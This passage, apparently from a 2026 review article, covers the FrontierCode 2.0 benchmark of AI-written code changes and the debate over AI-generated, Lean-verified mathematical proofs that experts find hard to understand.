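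In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues presented a benchmark that measures whether AI-written code changes meet maintainers' standards. They work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has larger and more varied tasks. More than 20 experienced open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning work from their own projects into a test with written criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. The other criteria add to a weighted score, much as in the rubrics used to train AI systems.

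Many of the criteria cover things the instructions leave out. Suppose a maintainer reports that a program gets dates wrong when it exports a file, and the import code has the same fault. An agent that fixes only the export code has done what the maintainer asked, but a careful colleague would have fixed both.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On the previous version of the benchmark, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%. Gemini 4 Argon fell much further, from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

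The share of changes that maintainers would merge is probably higher than the 49.1% score, because a change can pass every blocking criterion and still lose points on minor ones. The tasks are also deliberately hard, and an agent will do better on routine work. But maintainers still have to review every change, because they can't tell in advance which ones will pass.

Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and the quality checks often revealed unusual cases that the original change handled wrongly. In one project, an AI agent found a security flaw in code the maintainers had already merged. Agents can therefore help maintainers review code as well as give them more to review, though a maintainer still has to decide whether a reported flaw is real.

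### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms. Somebody first has to translate the proof into the program's formal language, which used to take years for a major theorem. AI now does much of the translation. Anthropic reports that its newest models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

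The check shows that the formal conclusion follows from the formal assumptions. As *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. For example, if someone accidentally assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion about it follows, so the program will accept a proof of nonsense.

Reading a theorem's formal statement is much less work than checking the whole proof, but it can still be difficult. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a result that AI translated into Lean. The translation gave the mathematicians complete confidence in their argument, but probably only a Lean expert could have understood the first formal version of the theorem. The mathematicians eventually found a much simpler way to state it, and colleagues with more Lean experience examined the verification.

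Researchers can tell readers how their work was checked. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) proposes labels for information theory papers that distinguish checks by the authors, an independent expert and a proof assistant. A theorem would normally need at least one of these checks before publication. The authors' willingness to accept responsibility for the paper would not count.

For many mathematicians, though, the main purpose of a proof is understanding, which even a perfect check doesn't provide. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on this, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives in full. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they consider solutions a "proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem nearly always brought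 new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers so quickly that this work won't happen.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the MIT mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues that AI is much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Its proofs may contain new ideas but bury them in elaborate calculations that can be exceptionally unpleasant to read. Mathematicians also get less credit for clarifying a discovery than for making it. A proof assistant spares mathematicians the work of checking an AI's proof, but they still have to work to learn from it.

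More polished writing may not solve the problem. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao notes that human authors tend to slow down and take extra care where they found the argument difficult, which shows readers where to concentrate. An AI-written proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. One website that collects open problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet offered to check and vouch for.

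Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Many people may have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some human proofs.

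The two sides therefore disagree less about the goal than about whether mathematicians will keep up. Nguyen's example shows that a community can use a proof no single member fully understands, but people wrote that proof over decades, and many of them understood parts of it. An AI can produce a long proof in days without anyone understanding any of it. Whether mathematicians then study it will depend partly on whether universities and journals reward that work, as Tao and Cohn both suggest.

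Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a proof assistant has verified it. This would keep mathematicians explaining their results, but it could hold back results that are useful without an explanation. An engineer who needs to know that an algorithm always finishes can rely on a verified proof, provided that the formal statement describes the right algorithm. Journals could meet both needs by publishing such results labelled as verified but not yet explained, and giving full credit to whoever explains them later.
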